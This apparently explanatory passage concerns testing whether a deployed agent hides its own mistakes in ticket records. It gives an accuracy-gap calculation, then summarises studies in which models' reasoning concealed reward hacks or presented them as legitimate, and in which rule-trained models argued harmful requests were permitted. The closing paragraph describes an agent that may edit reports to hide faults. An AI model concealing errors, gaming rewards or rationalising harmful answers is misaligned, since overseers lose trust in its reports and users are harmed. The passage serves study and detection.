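| Record accuracy | 60% / 60% | 85% / 85% | 80% / 45% |

With 200 faults of each kind, each gap has a margin of error of about 10 points, so chance alone would be unlikely to produce a gap of 25. If 80% of agents that hide mistakes and 5% of others showed such a gap, finding one would raise the company's estimate of the probability that its agent hides mistakes from 14% to about 72%. This assumes that whatever caused a false alarm in the first test doesn't also cause one in the second.

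An agent's reasoning is unreliable evidence of its goals, although reading it would be easier than measuring a deviation. Hu and colleagues trained four models on coding tasks with loopholes and examined the reasoning that accompanied confirmed hacks. The reasoning left out the hack or presented it as legitimate in about 30% of cases for two models and nearly all cases for the other two. The training had not rewarded concealment. Golechha and colleagues found that a KL penalty could also produce models that hacked while their reasoning described an honest solution.

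A model's earlier training also affects the reasons it gives. In another experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems. By the end of training, the rule-trained models answered about as often as the original one. But in 92% of their harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model. In one case, the model justified giving instructions for making a shiv by calling it "just a small weapon".

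Even a gap that appears under every score could be a habit. Training on closures may have taught the agent never to mention its own changes, and it might keep leaving them out without any goal in doing so. To check, the company can attach to every ticket an automatic report that names the change responsible for the fault, and tell the agent about it. A vague record then no longer hides anything. An agent acting from habit should keep writing vague records, while one that wants to hide its mistakes has less reason to and may try to edit the report instead.
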